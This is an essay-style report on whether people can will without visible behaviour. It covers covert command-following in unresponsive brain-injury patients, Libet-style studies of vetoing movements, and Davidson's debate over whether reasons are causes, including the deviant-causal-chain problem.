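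Gorenshtein and colleagues conclude that a difference between imagining and rest may show only that a patient is engaged in a task, not what she is imagining. This matters less if we want to know whether she is willing something than if we want to know what is in her mind, because a person who engages in a task when asked is still doing something. A greater worry is that an instruction might simply make a patient more alert for a while, and the analysis would count this as engagement.

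The researchers warn that these are not the false-positive rates for patients who hear a command and fail to follow it. They worked mostly from published descriptions, which leave many details unspecified. A second version of one method, written independently from the same article, flagged 96 per cent of a set of recordings, while their own version flagged 26.5 per cent. They also did not test functional MRI, so their results do not bear directly on Owen's patient or Monti's. The results do make it risky to conclude from a quarter of patients responding that a quarter are willing.

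### What a 25 per cent positive rate could mean

A made-up example shows how much the conclusions depend on the false-positive rate. Suppose a test catches 38 per cent of the patients who really follow commands, as in Bodien's visibly responsive group, and wrongly flags 5 per cent of those who don't. If it flags 250 of 1,000 unresponsive patients, about 606 of the 1,000 must be following commands. The test catches 230 of these and wrongly flags 20 of the other 394.

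In general, if *p* is the share of patients the test flags, *c* the share of followers it catches, and *e* the share of non-followers it wrongly flags, then the share who really follow commands is (*p* − *e*) / (*c* − *e*). With *p* at 25 per cent, the formula gives these illustrative results:

| Non-followers wrongly flagged | Implied followers, if the test catches 38% of them | Implied followers, if the test catches 70% of them |
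|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 61% | about 31% |
| 15% | about 43% | about 18% |
| 25% | none | none |

The middle column shows what happens if the test detects followers at the same rate whether or not they can visibly respond. The rate for those who cannot respond may be lower, if their injuries are worse overall, or higher, if the damage mostly affects movement and leaves their thinking intact. The last column shows what happens if the test does as well with them as it did in the least successful studies of healthy volunteers.

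Bodien and colleagues counted a patient as responding if either the scan or the EEG was positive, which also raises the false-positive rate. If each test wrongly flagged 5 per cent of patients who were not following the instruction, and their errors were independent, together they would wrongly flag almost 10 per cent. The two tests agreed hardly better than chance about which patients responded. Tests that miss most of the patients who do follow the instruction will often disagree even if both are sound, so this does not show that either is worthless. But one test's result for a particular patient gives little support to the other's.

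The same positive rate could therefore occur whether most of these patients were following commands or none were. The evidence that some unresponsive patients will things comes mainly from individuals who did something that chance or a stray word would be unlikely to produce. Monti's patient is the best example.

### Movements too small for a doctor to see

Whether a patient shows "no observable response" depends partly on who is looking. In *Computer vision detects covert voluntary facial movements in unresponsive brain injury patients*, Cheng, Swarna and colleagues (2025) filmed the faces of 37 people who had been comatose after a brain injury. Through headphones, they heard recorded commands to open their eyes, smile or stick out their tongue, each repeated ten times. A computer program then tracked individual pores on their skin with a resolution of about a fifth of a millimetre.

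Two trained medical students watched the same films without knowing the program's results. On average, they saw a response to 2.8 out of ten commands, while the program detected a response to 5.4. The program detected eye-opening in 30 of 36 patients, compared with 25 for the clinicians who examined them. It also detected eye-opening earlier, on average about nine days after the injury rather than thirteen. A doctor who wrote "no response" in a patient's notes could have accurately reported what he saw even though the patient's face was moving.

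These movements may not all have been willed, since people sometimes open their eyes at the sound of a voice without understanding the words. Cheng and colleagues therefore trained a second program to identify, from the movements alone, which of the three commands the patient had heard. It was right 81 per cent of the time for opening the eyes, 47 per cent for smiling and 37 per cent for sticking out the tongue. Guessing would be right about a third of the time, so this is reasonable evidence that eye-opening was specific to the command, and almost no evidence that sticking out the tongue was.

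A movement that a bystander could notice only with a good camera is still visible behaviour, because the camera records the body and not the brain. This weakens some apparent examples of willing without visible behaviour. When a researcher tells a patient to open and close her hand, and the only response detected is in her EEG, her fingers may have moved too little for anyone to notice. The tennis case is different because nobody asked the patient to move. Even if her face twitched while she was imagining, the twitch would not be what she had set out to do.

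### Whether imagining on request is an action

Klein (2017), in *Consciousness, Intention, and Command-Following in the Vegetative State*, disputes the assumption made so far that patients who follow an instruction to imagine something do so on purpose. He thinks that those who respond are probably conscious, but that their responses do not show intentional agency. He compares them with people who have severe akinetic mutism, a condition in which patients cannot form and maintain intentions to act. *Consciousness in the persistent vegetative state*, a blog post about Klein's argument, explains that such people can nevertheless follow instructions and answer questions, and may engage in complex activities with the right prompts.

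This is awkward even for Monti's patient, because his correct answers to questions no longer settle whether he acts intentionally. But a man who makes tea only when someone asks him to still makes it intentionally. He can't get started by himself, but an action can be intentional without a prior intention, as when someone waves to a friend. Klein could answer that in akinetic mutism the prompt plays the role that an intention plays in other people. The scanned patients did keep imagining for thirty seconds with nobody repeating the instruction, which suggests that something in them was keeping it going, but perhaps one prompt is enough for that. Klein's comparison does show a limit of the method, because every trial begins with an instruction and so no result can show that a patient ever wills anything unprompted.

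The British philosopher Galen Strawson raises a doubt that applies to healthy people as well. In *Mental Ballistics or the Involuntariness of Spontaneity* (2003), he argues that most of our thinking merely happens to us. We act when we set our minds to a problem or bring our attention back after it wanders, but the thoughts that come to us as a result are not things we do. On this view, a volunteer in the tennis task acts when she sets herself to imagine a game, and then a court appears in her mind, perhaps one she played on as a child. She didn't choose that court, because to choose it she would have had to think of it already.

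Alfred Mele, an American philosopher of action, accepts this last point but has a reply. In *Mental Action* (2009), he considers someone trying to think of seven animals whose names begin with "g". Nobody can set out to think of a goat without already having thought of one, so when "goat" comes to mind, the person has not intentionally thought of it. But if the person keeps going until they have seven animals, they have intentionally brought it about that they thought of seven. In the same way, a volunteer could intentionally keep an imaginary game of tennis going for thirty seconds without intending any particular stroke.

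The two philosophers disagree less than they seem to about whether people can will without visible behaviour. Strawson counts setting oneself to imagine something as an action, and a bystander can't see that either. They would disagree about how much of the thirty seconds is the volunteer's doing. Steady activity on a scan does not settle this, since she might be actively imagining the game throughout, or she might start it and then intervene only when her mind drifts. The activity stops at the cue to rest, which is some evidence that she controls it, because images and tunes that simply come to people do not usually go away when someone asks.

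## Deciding not to move

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (Book II, Chapter XXI), the English philosopher John Locke imagines a man who is carried into a room while asleep and locked in with a friend he has been longing to see. The man wakes and is glad to stay. Locke asks whether he stays voluntarily, and thinks nobody would doubt it, even though the man could not leave if he wanted to. A prisoner in the same room who longed to go home, but had given up trying to open the door, would sit just as still.

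Locke used the case to separate the voluntary from the free. The man stays voluntarily because he prefers staying to going. He would be free only if he could do either, depending on which he preferred, and the locked door prevents him from leaving. So the opposite of "voluntary" is "involuntary", not "necessary". Locke also held that a paralysed man sits still voluntarily if he would rather sit still than be somewhere else, although he can do nothing else.

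These examples show that people can be content with what they cannot change, but it is less clear that they will it. Locke himself warned that preferring is not quite willing, since a man might prefer flying to walking, but nobody would say that he wills to fly. He wrote that in willing, the mind knowingly exerts its control over some part of the person, "by employing it in, or withholding it from, any particular action". If the man in the locked room has not yet tried the door, he may think of leaving and stay in his chair, which fits this description well. If he knows that the door is locked, he seems to have no action left to withhold himself from, and his gladness is more like being pleased with the weather than like willing to stay.

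### Three people who do not bid

Suppose three people at an auction keep their hands in their laps while a clock comes up for sale. Ruth is thinking about lunch and has not noticed that the bidding has started. Martin is following it but thinks the clock costs too much. Joan has decided to bid and is about to raise her hand when she remembers her gas bill and keeps her hand down. All three look the same to the auctioneer, but Ruth is simply not acting, Martin is refraining on purpose, and Joan has formed an intention and cancelled it.

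Martin is the hardest of them to describe. Refraining sometimes involves an action, as when a policeman in Clarke's *Absence of action* (2012) holds his arm at his side to keep himself from shooting a fleeing suspect. But when Clarke forgets to stop and buy milk, his omission seems to be just an absence. Martin neither holds his arm down nor forgets anything. According to a review of Clarke's 2014 book *Omissions* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Clarke thinks someone can intentionally omit to do a thing without doing anything else instead or having decided against it. More controversially, he thinks the person need not even intend not to do it.

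This is plausible if we imagine Martin sitting through forty auction lots, aware each time that he could bid but seeing no point in it. It seems excessive to credit him with forty decisions, or even forty intentions. Locke would have credited him with forty volitions, because he held that a man who considers an action in his power must will either to do it or to refrain.

But if Martin has no intention, something else must make his omission intentional. It cannot be enough that he knew he could bid and wanted not to, because that could also be true of someone whose hand stayed down only because she had frozen with stage fright. The philosopher Carolina Sartorio has proposed that an intentional omission is typically caused by the person's omitting to intend the action. But Ruth, with her mind on lunch, did not form an intention to bid either, so this cannot be a full explanation. Shepherd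 argues in *Causalism and Intentional Omission* that Sartorio's causal account and one that Clarke defended in 2010 both fail for a similar reason.

If Clarke is right, Martin may stay still on purpose without having decided, intended or tried to, in which case he is not an example of willing as this report uses the word. Joan is a safer example because she made a decision at a particular moment, and without it her hand would have gone up. Experiments on refraining have mostly tried to put people in Joan's position.

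### Libet's veto

In 1983 the American neuroscientist Benjamin Libet and his colleagues published a study of when people become aware of wanting to move. Volunteers watched a fast-turning clock dial and made a small movement whenever they felt like it. Afterwards they reported where the dial had been when they first noticed the urge. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity that Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke had discovered in 1965. It can begin a second or more before an unprompted movement.

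In Libet's experiments, the readiness potential began to build up before the urge to move. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, put the gap at 300 milliseconds or more, while *The Compass of Commitment* (2025) puts it at about 200. Libet took the readiness potential as the sign of an unconscious decision to move, which the person learns of only once it is under way.

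As *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* explains, Libet thought that a readiness potential might not be sufficient for a movement, since the person could still consciously veto it. A man who feels an urge to hit someone can stop himself, even if the urge began unconsciously. Locke had added a similar power to suspend the fulfilment of one's desires when he revised his chapter, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke On Freedom*. Libet hoped that the veto would save at least part of our moral responsibility. That part would be rather small, because the right thing to do is often to act, and someone who could only suppress urges would never be responsible for acting.

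The obvious objection is that something must produce the veto too. If brain activity before a movement shows that consciousness did not start the movement, brain activity before a veto would show the same about the veto. *Predict or classify* includes a veto in its own model of decisions. It describes Libet as treating the veto as an act of the conscious mind with no correlate in brain activity, but it rejects this view and supposes that particular brain networks carry out the veto.

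Filevich, Kühn and Haggard (2013), in *There Is No Free Won't*, looked for brain activity that precedes a decision to hold back. On some trials, a signal left 13 participants free to choose between pressing a key at once and holding back briefly before pressing it. The researchers measured electrical activity at the top of the head in three 50-millisecond windows before the signal appeared, and found that it predicted the decision to hold back.

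This is evidence against a veto with no prior cause, but it does not show that people never veto their actions. Even if Joan's change of mind depends partly on what her brain was doing a moment earlier, she has still changed her mind. Filevich's participants pressed the key on every trial, so they were postponing an action rather than giving one up.

### Key presses that people cancelled

The researchers chose this design because when someone decides not to move, the experimenter has no response to time and cannot easily tell a cancelled action from one the person never planned. *The What, the When, and the Whether of Intentional Action*, a review of brain-imaging studies, identifies this as one obstacle to research on voluntary inhibition.

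Brass and Haggard (2007), in *To do or not to do*, scanned participants' brains during a version of Libet's task. Participants prepared to press a key, then either pressed it or, on trials they chose themselves, cancelled the press at the last moment. An area of the fronto-median cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, was more active when they cancelled than when they pressed the key. Brass and Haggard suggested that this area might be where the brain determines whether to act.

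A sceptic will ask whether the participants really intended to press the key. Someone who decides at the start of a trial that she will cancel cannot also intend to press, because she knows she won't. She can only act as if she were getting ready. One can respond by comparing the cancelled trials with control trials in which participants prepared no voluntary movement. The supplementary motor area and the neighbouring pre-SMA, which are involved in preparing spontaneous actions, were more active than in the control trials both when people pressed the key and when they cancelled. So they had probably prepared something. But people can prepare to do something without intending to do it, as when a sprinter practises getting into the blocks.

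Later experiments also pointed to other areas. Schel, Kühn and colleagues (2014), in *Neural correlates of intentional and stimulus-driven inhibition*, scanned people doing the "marble task", in which participants choose for themselves whether to make or withhold a response they are strongly inclined to make. According to the review, studies using this task found activity in parietal and lateral prefrontal cortex and in the pre-SMA. Brass and Haggard called their area only a candidate, and it seems wise to treat it as no more than that.

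### How late a movement can be stopped

In *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements*, Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues (2015) used a computer to detect players' readiness potentials and interrupt the players, so that the researchers didn't have to rely on people's word that they had been about to move. Players sat with one foot near a pedal. When a circle on a screen turned green, they were to wait two seconds and then press the pedal whenever they liked, unless the circle turned red first. Ten players completed the game, after the researchers dropped two whose readiness potentials were too weak for the computer to detect.

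At first the red lights came at random, and players pressed the pedal before any red light in 66.5 per cent of trials. The computer then learned to distinguish the 1.2 seconds of brain activity before each player's movements from activity at rest, and began to turn the light red whenever it predicted a press. Players now pressed first in only about 32 per cent of trials. Telling them about the computer and asking them to be unpredictable changed neither this figure nor the shape of their readiness potentials.

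If the red light came more than about 200 milliseconds before the calf muscle became active, players hardly ever moved. If it came later, they often started to move, although they could sometimes still avoid pressing the pedal down. The researchers called this limit the point of no return. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, a later account of the work, says the limit probably varies from trial to trial.

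In roughly 30 per cent of trials, the light turned red and the player did not move. Some of these players may have been about to press and stopped themselves, while others may not have been thinking of pressing when the computer wrongly predicted that they would. The researchers could not tell the two apart from the players' behaviour. But they also ran trials in which the computer made its prediction without changing the light, and many of these predictions came more than 200 milliseconds before the player moved. So some of the players who saw an early red light would probably have pressed the pedal if the light had stayed green.

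That makes them more like Joan than like Ruth, but it does not show that they had already decided to move. A person who would have moved half a second later has cancelled a decision only if she had made one, and researchers disagree about whether the early readiness potential is a sign of a decision.

### Drifting towards a threshold

Schurger and colleagues think that most of the build-up is noise. In their model, activity in the brain's motor system rises and falls at random, and the person moves when it crosses a threshold. If *x* is the level of activity, then over each short interval Δ*t*

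change in *x* = (*I* − *kx*)Δ*t* + random noise.

Here *I* is a weak, steady push towards moving, which comes from having agreed to move at some point, and *k* is a leak that pulls the activity back down. Without noise, *x* would settle at *I*/*k*. If that is a little below the threshold, the person is ready to move but needs a chance fluctuation to carry *x* over the threshold.

The average of many such episodes looks like steady preparation. Suppose a dog wanders about a field, and someone notes its position during the minute before each time it reaches the gate. On average, the dog will seem to have been heading for the gate, because the observer has left out the times it came close and wandered off again. In Libet's method, the researcher lines up the recordings by the moment of movement, and so leaves out build-ups that did not lead to movement.

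Schurger and colleagues chose the values in their model to match how long people waited before moving. The same values then reproduced the shape of the readiness potential very closely (*r*² = 0.96), up to 150 milliseconds before the movement. They also tested a prediction by interrupting people at random with a click that meant "move now". If activity drifts all the time, some clicks should come when it is near the threshold, and people should respond to those clicks faster. As predicted, the fastest responses followed a slow build-up that had begun before the click, although nobody could have known that the click was coming.

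On this account, a player who saw an early red light may have had nothing to veto. Her brain activity was drifting upwards, the light came on, and she stopped waiting for the moment to press. The model allows for a real veto in the last fraction of a second, after activity crosses the threshold, but the players had little time for one. *The Compass of Commitment* treats the readiness potential as a marker of inhibitory control, seen when people "grit their teeth" and suppress plans that would take them off course. If Schurger and colleagues are right, this interpretation needs more argument, because the potential can rise and fall in someone who has no plan to suppress.

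In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018) gave people a dull task in which they waited for a target and could skip ahead whenever they chose. In other trials, the researchers told them when to skip. Brain activity became less variable before the skips people chose for themselves, which suggests that a consistent process of preparation precedes these skips, as well as random noise.

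### Choices made for reasons

Nobody in Libet's experiment had any reason to move at one moment rather than another. Joan has a reason to keep her hand down, and so does the man who doesn't hit someone. In *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (2019), Maoz and colleagues tested whether having a reason affects the readiness potential. They showed 18 people pairs of charities and asked them to press a left or right key. In some blocks, the choice decided which charity would receive $1,000. In others, each charity got $500 regardless of the choice.

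People took more care over the choices that mattered. They needed 2.3 seconds on average, compared with 1.0 second when the choice made no difference, and they chose in line with their earlier ratings of the charities 91 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent. A clear readiness potential preceded the arbitrary presses, but it did not differ significantly from zero before the deliberate presses, the ones that mattered. In the last second before pressing, 14 of the 18 people showed a significant build-up for arbitrary choices and 5 showed one for deliberate choices.

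The abstract calls the potential "strikingly absent" from deliberate decisions. The researchers first tested the average voltage in the last half-second. This did not show whether the potential was absent or just small, although it gave moderate evidence of absence when they measured from a different baseline. They also tested for a steady build-up over the last second, a result that does not depend on the baseline, and found good evidence that there was none. So the potential was probably absent from the group's deliberate choices as a whole, but five people still showed a build-up, so "much reduced" is a safer claim about individuals. Either result fits Schurger's model well, because random fluctuations have much less influence on a choice if the merits of the two charities settle it.

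It also limits what Libet's experiments can show about refraining. People mostly refrain because they have a reason not to act, and his experiments removed all such reasons. But Maoz and colleagues studied choices between two key presses, not between pressing and keeping still, so their results don't show that a reasoned decision to do nothing has no unconscious beginnings.

### When keeping still is the aim

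None of this casts much doubt on Joan's case. The experimental results conflict over when a decision happens and what precedes it, not over whether people ever change their minds without moving. Joan also differs from someone who tries to raise a paralysed arm and fails. Her hand stays down because she decided that it should, so she has done what she intended.

Joan's case matters because it avoids an objection to cases of paralysis. A critic can treat paralysis as a breakdown, saying that willing is the first part of moving and that people who will without moving have only been cut off partway. Schopenhauer, who held that a real act of will is at once a movement of the body, might have said something like this. But nothing cut Joan off, and if her hand had moved, that would have shown that her decision had failed.

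Her stillness counts as a success only because her hand would otherwise have gone up. Locke's man would have stayed in the locked room whatever he decided, so he cannot take credit for staying there. But even if he knows the door is locked, he can get up and rattle the handle, so staying in his chair is up to him. Similarly, if paralysed people can try to move and fail, Locke's paralysed man can at least refrain from trying.

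We still don't know why the man stays in his chair. He is glad of his friend's company, but he has also just woken up, and the chair may be comfortable. The company and the comfort could both be reasons to sit there, and he might be aware of both but be sitting there for only one of them.

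## Davidson's climber and whether reasons are causes

The man in Locke's room likes both his friend's company and his chair, but he may be staying for only one of them. A natural suggestion is that he is staying for whichever one causes him to stay. But when Davidson took up this question in 1963, many philosophers were convinced that a reason could not cause anything. *Reasons, actions, and the will* gives the example of Gilbert, who kneels because he has decided to propose to Gertrude. Those philosophers thought that even this explanation did not name his decision as a cause of his kneeling.

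Davidson attacked this view in a 1963 paper, and in a 1973 paper he used the example of a climber to show the limits of his own view. *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001) reprints both.

### Reasons and causes as different kinds of thing

Wittgenstein contrasted reasons with causes in the Blue Book, a set of notes he dictated to students in the 1930s. Suppose someone shows a man a coloured piece of paper, tells him that this colour is "red", and later asks him to paint a red patch. If he explains his choice of colour by pointing to the sample and saying that his patch matches it, he gives a reason. *The Chain of Reasons* quotes Wittgenstein's description of giving a reason as "showing a way which leads to this action". If the man says instead that the colour has come to mind whenever he hears the word "red", ever since he first heard it while looking at the sample, he gives a cause.

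Wittgenstein thought that we know reasons and causes in different ways. A claim about a cause is a hypothesis, which we support by observing that one thing regularly follows another, but nobody needs such observations to know his own reason for painting a patch. Because we use "why" to ask about both, we are tempted to think of a motive as a cause seen from the inside.

Wittgenstein also allowed that the man might have painted the patch without thinking and pointed to the sample only afterwards, to justify what he had done. He would then be showing a way that leads to the action, but one he had not taken himself. So someone can give a good reason for what he did that was not the reason he did it. Davidson later built his case on this possibility.

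Anscombe also started from the question "Why?". O'Brien quotes her definition in *Actions and questions*: intentional actions are those to which a certain sense of this question applies, the sense in which a positive answer gives a reason for acting. The question does not apply if the person replies, "I did not know I was doing that," but it still applies if she replies, "For no particular reason."

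Anscombe also noticed a kind of answer that does not fit Wittgenstein's contrast well. A person who has knocked a cup off a table may explain that she was startled. She knows this without observing herself, just as she would know her reason, but being startled was not her reason for knocking the cup over. Anscombe called being startled a mental cause. A motive such as revenge differs from a mental cause because it involves ideas of good and harm. Anscombe concluded that "a motive is not a cause at all", but admitted that some cases are unclear, such as putting something down because someone told you to.

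The American philosopher A. I. Melden argued that the meaning of words like "want" rules out a causal connection between wanting and acting, because a cause must be logically distinct from its effect. We can describe a spark without mentioning the explosion it sets off, but we cannot say what it is to want to signal without mentioning signalling. Stout (1991), in *The Teleological Explanation of Action*, quotes Melden's claim that motives explain conduct in an altogether different sense from that in which a spark explains an explosion. Melden thought that when we learn that a driver raised his arm to signal, we learn what he was doing and how it fits with the road, the turning and the rules of driving, but we do not learn about an earlier event that made his arm go up.

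Scholars disagree about how far Wittgenstein and Anscombe shared this view. *Two Orders of Things* (2017) argues that Wittgenstein had arguments that reasons are not a species of cause, but that the arguments of the people he influenced overshadowed them. Browne (2018), in *Acting for a Reason*, thinks that later philosophers misread both Wittgenstein and Anscombe, and that neither was committed to denying that a reason for an action is a cause of it. Anscombe's remark about motives is hard to reconcile with Browne's reading, though her unclear cases give it some support. Melden certainly held the view, and most of Davidson's replies are to him.

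### Two reasons for poisoning Charles

Davidson accepted that a reason shows what the agent saw in the action. He called the agent's pro attitude together with her matching belief the "primary reason". A primary reason explains an action only under some descriptions. A man who alerts a prowler by turning on a light does one thing that we can describe in two ways. Wanting light is his reason for flipping the switch, but not for alerting the prowler. A primary reason also justifies an action only in a weak sense. A man may have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint, Davidson says, without ever believing it would be worth doing.

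Someone can have a primary reason for an action and perform the action without performing it for that reason. Suppose a man wants to lose weight, believes that exercise would help, and exercises, but only because a friend dared him to. To say that he exercised to lose weight, we have to say that he exercised because he had this desire and belief, not just that he had them and exercised. Davidson argued that this "because" is causal. He did not claim to have proved it, but thought that his opponents had no satisfactory alternative.

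He mentions someone who is poisoning Charles and wants both to save him pain and to get him out of the way. Suppose that Charles is dying painfully and that his nephew, who will inherit the house, puts poison in his tea. The nephew wants to spare Charles pain and to get the house, and he believes that the poison will achieve both. To find out which reason he acted on, we can ask what he would have done if he had had only one of them. If he would still have poisoned Charles had the house been left to someone else, but not had Charles been dying painlessly, he acted to spare Charles pain. If he would have done it had Charles been dying painlessly, but not had the house been left to someone else, he did it for the house. If he wouldn't have done it in either case, he needed both reasons.

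If both answers are "yes", either reason would have been enough, and we can't tell from the questions which one he acted on. Perhaps he acted on both, or perhaps only pity moved him and he hadn't thought about the house for weeks, although greed would have moved him if pity had not. Ordinary causes raise the same difficulty. A hospital's lights may be running on mains electricity even though a generator would have kept them on if the mains had failed. So the counterfactual questions are a way of finding out which reason someone acted on, not a definition of acting on it. But they fail with reasons just where they fail with causes, which gives some support to Davidson's view that the "because" is the same in both cases.

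On Melden's account, it is hard to tell the nephew's two reasons apart. One makes the poisoning a mercy killing and the other makes it a murder for gain. Both are familiar stories, and the act could belong to either when it is put in a wider setting. Davidson makes the same point about the driver, who may know that he ought to signal, know how to do it, and raise his arm as he comes to the turning, but could still have raised it to wave to someone.

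### How a want can cause what it is a want for

Davidson answered the argument from meaning by distinguishing events from our descriptions of them. Logical connections hold between descriptions, whereas one event causes another however we describe them. If the frost caused the leak, then "the cause of the leak caused the leak" is true by its meaning alone, but the frost still caused the leak. In the same way, the want could have caused the driver's arm to go up even if "wanting to signal" and "signalling" are connected in meaning.

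Melden might reply that wanting something is simply being disposed to do whatever one believes will achieve it. Saying that someone acted because she wanted to would then be like saying that sugar dissolved because it was soluble, which is hardly informative. Davidson answered that even solubility partly explains why the sugar dissolved, and that wants, unlike solubility, are not defined by a single test. Wants also show up in people's feelings and other actions, as when a man who wants light is annoyed that the bulb has burned out.

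His opponents also objected that wants and beliefs are states, which may last for years, while a cause is an event. Davidson pointed out that we say a bridge collapsed because of a structural defect, even though the defect had been there all along and some further event must have set off the collapse. In the driver's case, an obvious candidate for that event is his noticing that his turning was coming up.

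The objection from laws is more serious. Hume thought that if one event causes another, similar events must have similar effects. But people who receive the same threat do not all respond in the same way. Davidson agreed that no strict laws connect reasons with actions, and doubted that anyone could refine our rough generalisations into such laws, but he denied that this prevents reasons from being causes. Suppose that a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. Nobody would look for a law about events reported on those pages. Some law need only cover the two events under some description, and for reasons and actions that description may be neurological or physical.

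This also helps Davidson answer the objection that we know our reasons without evidence. A person who sees a rock break a window knows what broke it without knowing any law about which blows break windows. He also denied that people always know their reasons, since the poisoner could be wrong about which motive made him do it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Donald Davidson*, Davidson used several of Wittgenstein's ideas to attack the view that Wittgenstein had inspired. He was so successful that *Two Orders of Things* describes the causal view as the current orthodoxy in the philosophy of action.

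### The climber who loosens his hold

Ten years later, Davidson himself gave the best-known example of what the causal view leaves out. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would rid him of both. This want and belief unnerve him so much that his hand loosens.

The climber's want and belief make up a primary reason for loosening his hold, and they cause his hold to loosen. But he never chose to let go and did not do so intentionally. The loosening happened to him, like a sneeze. Philosophers call this a "deviant causal chain" because the right mental states cause the right movement in the wrong way. The waiter who staggered into the glasses is another example.

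The counterfactual questions also fail to distinguish this climber from one who coldly decided to drop his companion. In both cases, the climber's hand would have stayed closed if he had not wanted to be rid of the weight, or had not believed that letting go would achieve this. These questions can help us tell which of two reasons someone acted on, but only if we already assume that he was acting.

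The climber example does not undermine Davidson's original argument that someone acts for a reason only if that reason causes the action. It shows only that such causation is not enough. Similarly, a postman delivers a letter only if it reaches the house, but a letter can also reach the house because the wind blew it onto the doorstep. In 1963 Davidson still looked forward to a statement of sufficient conditions for intentional action. By 1973 he despaired of spelling out how wants and beliefs must cause an action to be the agent's reasons for it.

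### The right kind of route

One suggestion, from the Australian philosopher David Armstrong, was that an agent brings about a result intentionally only if it comes about roughly as the agent had reasoned it would. Davidson discusses an example of Daniel Bennett's, in which a man shoots at someone and misses badly, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man wanted to kill him, and by firing he did, but we hesitate to say that he killed him intentionally. The man had reasoned that the trigger would fire the gun and the bullet would hit the victim, not that the shot would stampede any pigs.

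This deals fairly well with cases that go wrong outside the body, but the climber's case goes wrong before the rope has left his hand. If he had a plan, it was to loosen his hold and so be rid of the weight, and that is just what happened.

We might add that the want and belief must first make the climber want to loosen his hold, and that this second want must cause the movement. Davidson replied that we would then have to ask how the original want and belief caused the second want, and how the second want caused his hand to loosen. Replacing the second want with a decision does not help. Suppose the climber decides to let go on the count of three, but at "two" horror at his decision makes his hand go slack. His decision caused his hand to open, but he did not let go intentionally. Any state of mind we insert before the movement might frighten him.

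### Guiding a movement and responding to its content

Another approach is to look at what happens during the movement. *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* traces this idea back to Irving Thalberg, who took it from Frankfurt, a critic of the causal theory. An agent usually monitors what she is doing and corrects it as she goes. A climber who was letting go on purpose would shake the rope free if it caught on his glove, and might stop if he saw his companion reach a ledge. The unnerved climber's hand would loosen without any such adjustment.

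But some actions are over too quickly for anyone to correct them. Someone who snaps her fingers does so intentionally, although she can't adjust the snap once it is under way. Even if she would have corrected it given more time, that doesn't show she was guiding it, because the unnerved climber would also have tightened his grip again given more time. The intervention has to serve the purpose of the movement, so we still need to know what gives the movement that purpose.

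A third repair requires the movement to be sensitive to the content of the mental state that causes it. If the climber had decided to lift only two fingers, or to let out half a metre of rope, acting on that decision would have moved his hand differently, but fright would have opened it in the same way whatever he had decided. This requirement excludes even the climber who goes slack on the count of two. The American philosopher Fred Dretske similarly required an inner state to cause behaviour because of what it indicates.

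The British philosopher Christopher Peacocke described a case in which this rule seems to fail. A neurophysiologist reads a patient's intentions from her brain and then stimulates the nerves to her muscles, so that she makes exactly the movement she intended. The movement is fully sensitive to her intention, because if she had intended a different one, the neurophysiologist would have produced that instead. Peacocke thought the movement was still not her action, since she did not originate it. He therefore added the condition that the causal chain must not run through another person's intentions.

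This addition rules out too much. The New Zealand philosopher John Bishop imagined an assistant who holds together two wires connecting a patient's nerves. The patient moves only because the assistant intends to keep holding the wires, but it is hard to deny that the patient acts. Bishop thought feedback distinguished this case from Peacocke's. An agent controls her movement by receiving information about where her limbs are, and in Peacocke's case the neurophysiologist, if anyone, receives that information. So Bishop required any feedback to go to the agent herself.

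*Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* objects that if the neurophysiologist can connect the patient's brain to her muscles, he can also send feedback from her muscles to her brain. We would then have no more reason than before to call the movement hers. The paper's other counterexample, in which mirrors and fake images mislead an agent about her own hand, is less convincing. The hand's movement is supposed to match her intention only by accident, but such a movement hardly seems sensitive to what she intended.

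Peacocke's case may be less damaging than it looks. A device that turned T17's attempts at words into speech would also read signals from a brain and act on them, and we would naturally call the result T17's speech. The neurophysiologist differs from the device because he can refuse. If he reads the patient's intention and then decides whether to carry it out, he is like a soldier obeying an order, and the movement is at least partly his own doing. If he passes on every signal without thinking, the patient has a much better claim to the movement. The opening of the climber's hand was nobody's action, whereas here the doubt is about whose action the movement is. Sensitivity may therefore separate actions from mere happenings quite well, even if we cannot use it to determine who is acting.

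Browne thinks it is a mistake to look for a general account of what makes something an action done for a reason. He imagines a friend who comes to a crossroads and turns left because a sign points that way. A stranger who has never heard of signposts sees the same piece of wood, and it makes him decide to turn left. The sign prompts both to turn, but only the friend follows it. She may do so automatically, so the difference need not lie in anything that passes through her mind. Following Wittgenstein, Browne holds that we can only describe examples of acting for a reason and the circumstances that make them so. This explains why nobody has found a missing link in the causal chain. But it does not show which of his reasons the nephew acted on, since he understands mercy and inheritance equally well.

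### If reasons are facts

Wants and beliefs may not be reasons. Stout's example is Boris, who returns a jacket because he cannot afford it. Like Othello, Boris would give a reason about the world, not about his own beliefs. The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy takes such answers literally and holds that reasons are usually facts, not states of the agent's mind. He also accepts that people can act for reasons that turn out to be false. If Boris misread his bank statement and could afford the jacket after all, his reason for returning it is still that he could not afford it.

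It would be odd to call reasons of this kind causes, because the fact that someone threw a stone cannot break a window as the stone can. The nephew acted in the light of Charles's pain and not in the light of the house. For Dancy, that is all there is to his having acted on one reason and not the other, with no difference between causes behind it.

Davidson could complain that this only repeats what he wanted explained. He could also accept most of what Dancy says about reasons. He noted that people often give facts as their reasons, such as "You stepped on my toes", but added that this fact explains why I stepped on yours only if I believed it. So even if the nephew's reason was Charles's pain, we can ask whether being aware of that pain made the nephew poison the tea. Dancy may be right about what reasons are, but that wouldn't settle whether acting for a reason involves a cause.

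Stout also thinks that explanations by outside facts are more basic than explanations by beliefs and wants, but he still holds that actions are caused. On his account, an action is the result of a causal process that adapts what it produces to whatever it is objectively rational to do. If there had been a bolt in the rock, a climber who wanted only to be rid of the weight could have clipped the rope to it. The frightened climber's hand would have opened anyway, so it was not adapting to what the situation called for. Stout believes that this notion of a process could free the causal theory from the problem of deviant chains.

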